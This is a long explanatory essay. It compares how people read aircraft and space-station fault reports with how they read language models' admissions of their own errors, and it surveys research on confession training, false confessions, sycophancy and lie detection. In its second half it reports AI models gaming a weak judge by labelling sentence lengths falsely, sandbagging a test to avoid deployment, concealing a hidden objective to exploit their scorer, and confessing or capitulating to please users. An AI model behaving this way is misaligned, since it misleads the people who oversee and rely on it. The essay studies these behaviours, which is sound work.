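The pilots compared both sets of readings with the standby instruments and correctly concluded that the captain's were wrong. The first officer took over flying. When the aircraft kept trimming its nose down, the captain switched off the electric trim, and they continued to Jakarta. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the captain then logged the disagreement messages but not the shaking control column or the trim problem.

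Maintenance staff in Jakarta used that entry to decide what to fix. They flushed the left-hand modules that measure air pressure and cleaned an electrical connector. Ground tests were satisfactory, and the staff released the aircraft. It took off the next morning with another crew, the same warnings returned, and it crashed about 13 minutes into the flight. All 189 people on board died.

The replacement angle-of-attack sensor had been reading 21 degrees too high. The aircraft uses this angle to correct its speed and altitude readings, so the disagreement messages were true but described symptoms of the fault. The pressure modules could pass every test in Jakarta while the sensor's readings were still wrong. A flight control system called MCAS took its data from this one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

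According to FlightGlobal, investigators verified that a test available earlier to the engineer in Denpasar "should have" revealed a 21-degree misalignment. The engineer supplied photographs as evidence of a satisfactory test, but they showed equipment on a different aircraft. Investigators could not determine the test's result.

The 737 MAX was also supposed to have an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, which would have pointed maintenance staff much closer to the fault. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) lists the investigation's nine contributing factors, including that this alert was not correctly enabled during the aircraft's development. The aircraft therefore reported two consequences of the bad sensor but not the sensor fault itself.

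### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending bursts of wrong values. These units supply data on the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received a stream of fault messages, along with warnings that the aircraft was both stalling and flying too fast. One of the messages reported a fault in the inertial half of the failing unit.

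Two minutes after the wrong values began, the flight control computers pitched the nose down in response to a false angle of attack. A second, smaller dive followed a few minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

The pilots could best check the reports by comparing instruments. The captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by the standby instruments. The pilots had good reason to dismiss the stall and overspeed warnings, but they could not rule out another dive, and they diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

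Investigators later tested the unit extensively and could not make it fail again. They still concluded that it had failed, because the flight recorder had preserved the false values. This independent record from the time of the fault was much better evidence than a clean test months later. The ATSB also established that the other two units had worked correctly throughout.

The unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so the flight control computers could, for example, receive an altitude as an angle of attack. The investigation never found the trigger. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that investigators thought a nearby naval radio station, which some people suspected, was an unlikely cause.

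The unit's reports on itself were only partly right. It flagged a fault in its inertial half but not in the air data that caused the dives. Aviation Safety Network reproduces a safety finding that the unit's built-in test was not effective at flagging the affected data as invalid. The manufacturer's analysis of how the unit could fail had not identified this kind of failure, so its engineers had no reason to design a test for it.

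### The ammonia alarm on the International Space Station

At about 4 a.m. Eastern time on 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated a possible ammonia leak in the American section. The station uses water to collect heat inside and toxic ammonia to carry it to radiators outside. According to *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (Bergin, 2015), controllers on the ground saw the pressure rise in one of the water loops, as it would if ammonia were leaking into the water.

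The crew put on masks, moved to the Russian section and closed the hatch without waiting to find out whether the alarm was real. Controllers let them back in briefly, then sent them out again after noticing that the cabin pressure was rising, according to *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015).

Controllers had to decide whether the readings came from a leak or from faulty equipment. Either could explain the rising pressure in the water loop. Rising cabin pressure made a leak look more likely, because escaping ammonia would add gas to the cabin. But after about five hours there was still no other sign of ammonia, and the additional station data that had come in looked normal. Mission control told the crew it was "becoming a stronger case that this was a false indication", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Crew evacuates US segment of space station*. Controllers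 suspected a fault in a sensor or in a computer that relayed its data.

While NASA was saying publicly that it had no data to confirm a leak, the Russian space agency told news outlets in Moscow that toxic ammonia had escaped.

*NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015* (Boucher, 2015) reproduces NASA's daily report, which traced the alarm to a false indication from one of the relay computers. Controllers restarted the computer and its readings returned to normal. This was stronger evidence of a false alarm than a successful reset usually is, because restarting a computer would not stop a real leak, and the pressure should have stayed high if there had been one.

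Controllers still did not rely on the restart alone. About 11 hours after the alarm, crew members went back in wearing masks, tested the air and found no ammonia. The test measured ammonia directly and did not depend on the suspect computer.

### What the clean checks were worth

| Case | Was the machine's report true? | Could the clean check have found the fault? | How people read the clean check |
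|---|---|---|---|
| AirAsia 8501 | Yes | Very unlikely, as the fault came and went | The fault was cured |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes, but it described symptoms | No, the tests in Jakarta covered other parts | The fault was cured |
| Qantas 72 | Partly | Apparently not, as no test reproduced it | The unit had failed anyway |
| Space station | No | Yes | There was no leak |

In both fatal cases, people took a passed check as proof that nothing was wrong, although the check had little or no chance of finding the fault. A rough calculation shows how weak the AirAsia tests must have been. In the earlier worked example, the workshop bench caught 40% of intermittent faults. If the A320's ground tests had been that good and independent of one another, a limiter with cracked solder would have passed 23 times in a row in only about one in 127,000 cases. The joints may not have been cracked all year, but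 even the 14 passes in November and December would happen in only about one in 1,300 cases. The tests were probably much worse than the bench at finding this fault, so 23 passes were hardly better evidence of a working limiter than one.

The Lion Air case casts doubt on a more basic assumption behind calculations about clean checks, that somebody did the check properly and recorded the actual result. The photographs from Denpasar suggest that a department should also allow for the chance that a check recorded as passed was not passed.

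Resetting a computer can also clear the condition that a test is meant to detect. On the A320, technicians often reset the computers just before testing them. Testing first would have been better, though it might still have missed the cracked solder, which could reconnect on its own.

### How repetition made a report routine

On 19 December, AirAsia pilots answered all 22 of the limiter's reports with the displayed reset, which worked each time. This was not a simple cry-wolf effect, since the crews did not ignore the reports. Their response became routine, and each successful reset gave people another reason to think they knew what the problem was and how to deal with it, while the underlying fault was getting worse.

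The timing of the reports was better evidence than any of the tests. Chance alone should produce reports at a fairly steady rate, but these rose from less than one a month to nine in December. A worsening monitor could also have caused the increase, but either way the problem needed more than another reset. The airline could easily miss the pattern because its reliability reports were based on faults that pilots had written down, not on the list that the aircraft printed automatically after each flight. The November report counted four pilot reports of the problem and recorded that no further action was required. On 23 December, the printed list contained four limiter faults, while the pilots' log contained none.

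On the last flight, the repeated cautions seem to have had a different effect. KNKT suggests that the pilots may have tried something new because the caution kept returning after the approved reset. If so, they took the caution seriously enough to want it gone, and a less concerned crew might have been safer.

Lion Air's reports also recurred from flight to flight, but different people dealt with each one. The pilots who flew to Jakarta knew that the control column had shaken all the way and that switching off the trim had helped, but the next crew did not. Repeated reports can make people more or less suspicious, depending partly on whether anyone sees the whole series.

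### When was it cheap to obey?

The station's crew spent most of a day sheltering in the Russian section. NASA deferred the planned activities and had to restart the equipment it had shut down. A real leak could have killed the crew, so even a very small chance of one justified sheltering. The crew also had a procedure ready, so nobody had to judge at 4 a.m. whether the alarm was plausible. In SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015), the former station commander Chris Hadfield said he had lost count of how often crews practised the procedure in simulators.

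The procedure was safe whether or not the alarm was true, which matters as much as the time and effort it takes. Pulling circuit breakers takes only a few seconds, but it could make a healthy aircraft harder to fly. Leaving a crew to improvise a response to a doubtful report can be more dangerous than having them ignore it.

The A320's pilots could have safely silenced the caution for the rest of the flight with the emergency-cancel button, which KNKT found worked well for this fault in a simulator. But the manual reserved the button for spurious cautions, so a crew that believed the caution had no approved way to acknowledge it once and carry on. KNKT recommended that Airbus consider providing one.

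For the crew flying to Jakarta, acting on the fault reports would have meant diverting, with the delay and expense that involved. KNKT notes that none of the checklists they used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. They had found a way to control the aircraft, and continuing probably looked reasonable. On the ground, keeping the aircraft out of service for a wider search would have meant cancelling some flights.

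On the A330, crews lost the least by switching off the bad unit, since the aircraft had two others. The pilots of Qantas 72 had no procedure for doing this with the fault they saw, and Airbus issued one only after the accident. When a similar unit on another Qantas A330 began to send false values that December, the crew switched it off and the aircraft did not dive. The procedure may not be the reason, because false values seldom caused a dive anyway.

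### What accident reports cannot show

Accident investigations start from a bad outcome, so they include hardly any of the reports that people were right to dismiss. Suppose crews dismiss 10,000 unconfirmed reports, of which 9,900 are false, and one of the 100 true ones leads to a crash. The crews were right 99% of the time, but the only investigation will be of a crew that dismissed a true report. Someone who read only accident files would conclude that unconfirmed reports are nearly always right.

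Dismissing these reports could still be a bad policy, because one crash in 10,000 reports could easily be too many. To judge this, an airline needs to know about all 10,000 reports, including what happened when crews acted on them. Diversions and needless repairs also have costs and risks, but they seldom lead to long investigations.

Investigators sometimes report how often a failure has happened. The Qantas report describes the dive as the only known one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. It also identifies two other occasions when a unit sent similar false values and the aircraft flew on normally. But neither figure shows how often crews receive fault messages from these units, or how often crews are right to doubt them.

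This section includes the station alarm because it was dramatic rather than because it did harm, so it partly balances the selection of cases. It still doesn't represent false alarms well, since most never reach the news.

Hindsight affects how people judge these cases. Anyone who knows about the cracked solder will see 23 reports as a clear warning, but technicians saw them one at a time, mixed with other defects, and followed their manual. Hindsight also affects how people judge false alarms. The station's programme manager said after the scare that the crew had never been at risk. As far as anyone now knows, that was right, but the controllers who ordered the second evacuation could not have known it.

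Accident reports are also weak evidence of what people believed. The A320's cockpit recorder captured the pilots talking before somebody cut the power, but investigators could not make out the words. KNKT therefore writes only that seeing the earlier reset "may have" led the captain to try it. It inferred much of the rest from switch positions and control movements, which show what the pilots did but not why. The Qantas pilots survived and could explain their actions, but only after they knew how the flight had ended.

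A single crash cannot show how much disbelief contributed. The AirAsia crew also failed to recognise a stall, and the nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash include Boeing's decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor. KNKT warns that its reports cover only matters of safety significance and "may be misleading if used for any other purpose".

These investigations can establish that something is possible, such as a real fault passing its test 23 times. To learn how often it happens, somebody would have to examine flights that ended safely with the same care. For example, the A320's flight recorder held data from the 73 flights before the accident. The limiter had failed on 13 of them, and all 13 landed safely. Investigators read the data only because the aircraft crashed the next time the fault occurred in flight.

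## Do people judge a language model's reports of its own errors in the same way?

Nobody has directly compared how people judge error reports from language models and from other machines, but there are good reasons to judge them differently. A user can often make a language model admit an error just by objecting to its answer, whereas a pilot's complaints will not make an aircraft computer flag a sensor. Researchers have measured how often models admit to errors they did not make, and how people respond when a model expresses doubt. No published experiment appears to have given people a false admission and measured their trust.

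### A report from the system it describes

A built-in test is usually a separate circuit or program, so it can fail while the unit it tests keeps working. When a language model reports an error, the network that wrote the answer also writes the report. (Words such as "admit" and "confess" describe the text here and do not imply that the model feels anything.)

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, point out that a model reporting on its own answer can draw on the internal activity that produced it, including anything it never put into words. They have not yet measured how much this helps. But one defect can spoil both the answer and the report. A model that misreads an instruction may well misread it again when it reviews its work.

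Engineers set the limits for a machine's built-in test, but a language model learns when to report an error through training examples and rewards. If people reward agreeable replies, the model may learn to report an error whenever a user complains.

Many of these reports also cannot be tested directly, as a machine part can be in a workshop. Anyone can count the words in a letter that a model reports is too long, but there is no similar test for a model's report that it gave a wrong answer on purpose to look less capable.

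### How OpenAI trains a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the most developed attempt to build a fault monitor into a language model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message from the operator, not the user, then asks for a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every stated or implied instruction the answer should have followed, explains whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything ambiguous or uncertain.

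During training, a second model scores the report on how complete its list is, how accurate its verdicts are and how well it covers the uncertainties. The answer gets a separate reward, which the report does not affect. A model that cheats and then admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for its honesty.

The judge is not told whether the answer really broke an instruction. If OpenAI knew, it could penalise the answer directly and would not need a confession. The method relies on the idea that a true account, backed by evidence, is easier to produce than a false one that will convince the judge.

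Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more reward on average. Lying about the trick afterwards might also work half the time, but an honest confession can show exactly how the trick works. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

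An experiment with a weak judge supported this. The tasks set a length for each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the rule.

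The argument is strongest for deliberate cheating, because the model then has the evidence it needs. OpenAI found that almost all the cases where the model failed to confess involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes it had not detected. The faulty unit on Qantas 72 had a similar gap, because its built-in test was not designed to look for the failure that occurred.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved badly, training generally made it more likely to say that it had broken an instruction rather than that it was unsure. Confessions seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), where a model scoring above 50% would not be put into use. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that the threshold was why. Maintenance crews have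 the same problem when a test detects a failure but does not trace its cause.

### What does the 4.4% measure?

Each answer and its report can combine in four ways:

| | Model confesses | Model does not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer broke an instruction | True confession | Miss |
| Answer followed its instructions | False confession | Correct silence |

OpenAI reports that misses, in which the model broke an instruction and then did not confess, averaged 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This appears to be a share of all answers, not only of those that broke an instruction, but OpenAI's announcement does not include the denominator. If it is a share of all answers, the model failed to confess in 22% of the bad answers if it broke an instruction in 20% of all answers, and in 44% if it broke one in only 10%.

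The announcement gives no overall rate for false confessions, which users would need to judge how far to trust a confession. OpenAI says that confessions are very likely to be accurate and that most errors come from honest confusion. Barak and colleagues add that when the model had not behaved badly, it usually denied bad behaviour or did not mention any, and that training had little effect on this.

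"Usually" could describe very different levels of reliability. Suppose 50 of 1,000 everyday answers break an instruction and the model confesses to 40 of them. If it also confesses falsely after 1% of the other 950 answers, about 81% of its confessions are true. If that rate is 10%, only about 30% are true. Broken instructions should also be rarer in ordinary use than in tests built to provoke them, so confessions that were reliable in the tests could be much less reliable outside them.

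The reward might encourage some false confessions. Barak and colleagues argue that a judge can easily verify a specific claim of wrongdoing, which should discourage a model from falsely confessing that it missed a word count. But the judge can't check a claim about motive, so the model would have less reason not to invent one. This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has reported seeing it happen.

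*Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses a different side effect. Confession training changes the same weights (the numbers a network learns) that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. The paper's method instead puts an honest persona in an add-on that stays off while the model answers. This protects the answers but does not guarantee that the persona's reports are true.

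### Confessions from models with nothing to confess

Some models report faults they do not have when asked about them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 questions about each of four bad habits, such as inventing citations. Nobody had trained it to have these habits, but it reported having them in 31 of 160 answers (19%). Of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, one did so in one answer out of 160 and the other in four. A few of Llama's reports may be partly true, since ordinary models do sometimes invent citations.

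Small changes in wording could change Llama's answer. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective". The researchers put the same questions to a version whose actual hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. This version denied having been trained to exploit them, but answered yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it.

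Language models differ in how often they confess falsely. On 11 questions about sandbagging, Llama 3.3 70B confessed falsely three times and a smaller Llama model six times, while three models from Google and OpenAI never did.

A detailed confession is not necessarily truer than a vague one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted bad habit produced a specific and sinister-sounding confession. It repeatedly claimed goals of maximising engagement and collecting data, and the details depended largely on the question. A maintenance message that gives a component and a voltage normally comes from a measurement, but a language model can write an equally precise confession without measuring anything.

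### What happens when a user objects?

Research on this began with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that sycophancy was widespread among assistants trained on human ratings, and traced it partly to biases in those ratings. Laban and colleagues then found that models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17% on average.

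Newer results are more mixed. Alnasser and colleagues challenged the answers of 14 models and used one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, to classify the 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, dropped or replaced it in about 17%, and softened it in the rest. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in 2025, abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

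About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. From these figures, the apology rate works out at about 30% for replies in which models kept their claim and 39% for replies in which they changed it. An apology therefore raises the odds that the model has changed its claim by a factor of only 1.3, so it is very weak evidence of a change.

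Apologies also depended on the user's tone. Models apologised after 22.5% of mild challenges, such as "I don't think that's quite right", and 42.4% of strong ones, such as "That's completely false", though the two kinds of challenge made the same criticism. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so most apologies for those answers were probably for errors that did not exist. Some may have been mere politeness, but a user could easily read them as admissions of error.

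In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions, then objected to their answers without giving a reason. Lee counted both the right answers that the models dropped and the wrong ones they fixed. The models could reply in at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words) in some runs and 1,024 in others.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
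|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, science | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

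(The first and last changes in accuracy were not statistically significant.)

When they had room to reason, the Qwen models corrected many more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. This may partly explain why other studies found that pressure did more harm. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models dropped 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. The kind of pressure mattered there too, since plain doubt had the most effect on one model and emotional appeals on the other.

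Lee gives a rule for when objecting helps. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers the model drops and *c* the share of wrong answers it fixes, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

so an objection improves accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is 76%.

The base-rate problem applies here too. If a user objected to every answer Qwen3-4B gave to 1,000 general-knowledge questions, the model would drop about 90 right answers and fix about 147 wrong ones, so 62% of the changes would be repairs. If 96% of its answers had been right initially, the same rates would give 131 dropped answers and 17 fixed ones, and only 12% of the changes would be repairs. The rates would probably not stay the same, because the model dropped just 3.6% of its right answers on easier science questions. But a user who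 objects to every answer from a very accurate model should still expect many of the resulting corrections to be mistakes.

A model may concede in words without changing its answer. On the general-knowledge questions, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" but dropped only 20% of its right answers. The Qwen models almost never made such a concession while keeping a right answer.

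Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B less compliant by altering its internal activity while it answered without reasoning. One setting stopped the model from dropping any right answers, but also cut the share of wrong answers it fixed from 13.8% to 1.5%. Designers of built-in tests face the same trade-off when they filter out brief anomalies. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference.

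Other training choices can make the problem worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated false beliefs. Written reasoning seems to help. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), it protected right answers more than wrong ones, although models still gave up some right answers.

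### How do users respond to doubt and error?

Many people do not lose trust after a language model makes a mistake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers. Of those who used language models, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large fall. Some of those reporting a large fall apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Others trusted the models for everyday questions but not for important ones.

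*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in how much people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five, then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, that chance would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell less than a third as much as the tool's apparent value. The comparison is rough because success also depended on the instructions people wrote for the tool.

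In both studies, people saw the errors, found them or were shown them. A model that expresses doubt about its own answers comes closer to reporting its own faults. In an early study from 2024, Kim and colleagues tested a medical search engine whose wrong answers included expressions of doubt, worded either in the first person or impersonally. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) concludes from controlled studies that such language can change how much people rely on an answer.

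Relying less on a model is only useful if people become more selective about which answers they accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores did make people more selective but did not improve their decisions, because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Similarly, telling a mechanic that a unit is doubtful would not help much if the mechanic had no test bench and nobody could tell whether the unit worked.

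Expressing moderate doubt may even raise trust in a model. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found higher trust when a model stated a medium level of uncertainty. Perhaps people take such doubt as a sign of care, as some took a robot's acknowledgment of a visible failure.

Warnings seem to work better when they are more specific. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed user studies and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. For example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they took its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail improved people's ability to detect errors across three kinds of task. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, probably by making the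 answers easier to check, though *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can also raise trust when they barely support the answer.

A model could also present the case against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with science and mathematics problems too hard for most participants to check. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

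Both groups accepted 57% of answers overall, so the arguments against the answers did not make people more suspicious, only slightly better at choosing which answers to accept. However, each group had 25 people and made about 200 judgements, and chance could easily produce an improvement of this size. One model wrote the answers and another wrote the arguments, so the test was closer to one model criticising another than to a model reporting its own errors.

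### What if the admission is false?

None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate appears to give users a false admission, meaning a report of an error in a correct answer, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The studies typically present a wrong answer and measure whether people accept it.

If hedging makes people reject right and wrong answers alike, a false admission of error would probably make many of them give up a right answer. They might then trust the model more because it seems honest, or less because it seems unreliable. Jones and colleagues found that a persuasive model's record of errors affects people's trust much less when nobody tells them about it. Similarly, users might not trust a model less for repeated false admissions if they never learn that the admissions were false.

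Users may also mistake their own influence for evidence. When a person doubts an answer and objects to it, and the model apologises, the apology seems to confirm the doubt. But the objection helped to produce the apology, so the apology should count for much less than an aircraft's fault report, which a pilot's suspicion does not cause. Nobody has measured whether people discount the apology for this reason.

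An experiment could test this by having a model answer questions correctly and, after some answers, report a specific error it had not made. Some participants would get these reports unprompted and others only after objecting to the answer. Half of each group would then see a reliable check showing that the answer was right. Researchers could measure whether people kept the answer, whether they checked the next one, and how much they believed the model's next error report.

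### What could serve as a check?

Running the task again is the simplest check. It works best in a new conversation without the user's complaint, because repeating the complaint would bring back the pressure that produced the admission. If several new attempts agree with each other but not with the original answer, the admission is more believable.

If repeated attempts agree with the original answer, that is weaker evidence that the model's admission of error was false, because every attempt shares the same training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen models whose developer had trained them to censor political topics. The models often gave false answers and only occasionally true ones, so taking the majority of several attempts could confirm a falsehood. A new attempt also can't show what the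 model did the first time. If a coding assistant reports that it skipped a test, the user needs a log of its commands to check the report, much as the Qantas investigators needed the flight recorder.

Asking the model to assess its answer separately can work well. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to classify their own answers as true or false, the models did almost as well as an uncensored model. They evidently had the facts but had learned not to state them. The method should help less when a model is simply mistaken, since it would probably repeat the mistake when assessing its answer.

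An outside test avoids this problem if it does not share the model's weaknesses. The judge in OpenAI's experiment could not count words reliably, but a very short program can. Users can look up a citation or run code, but many do not. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

Researchers can also test a model's self-reports with questions whose answers they already know. Cooney and colleagues asked about habits that a model did not have as well as those it did. Asking about the absent habits is like connecting a fault monitor to a unit known to be good. If a Llama model without a habit reports having it 20% of the time, the same rate in a version suspected of having the habit is no evidence that it does.

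Another option is to look inside the model. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors that classify statements as lies from a model's internal activity or from the probabilities it gives to words. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Typical scores fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 when models were prompted to lie to between 0.50 and 0.65 when they had been trained to lie. A separate judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

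A perfect lie detector could show whether a model was contradicting what it believed, but not whether its confession was true. A model with poor access to its own workings might sincerely report a fault that does not exist, and the detector would not flag the report.

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In one that Anthropic lists, Activation Oracles (December 2025), researchers train language models to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works. These answers also come from a trained model, so, like a confession, they could be fluent and wrong. Before using such a tool to confirm a fault, an engineer would want to know how often it reports that fault in a model that does not have it.
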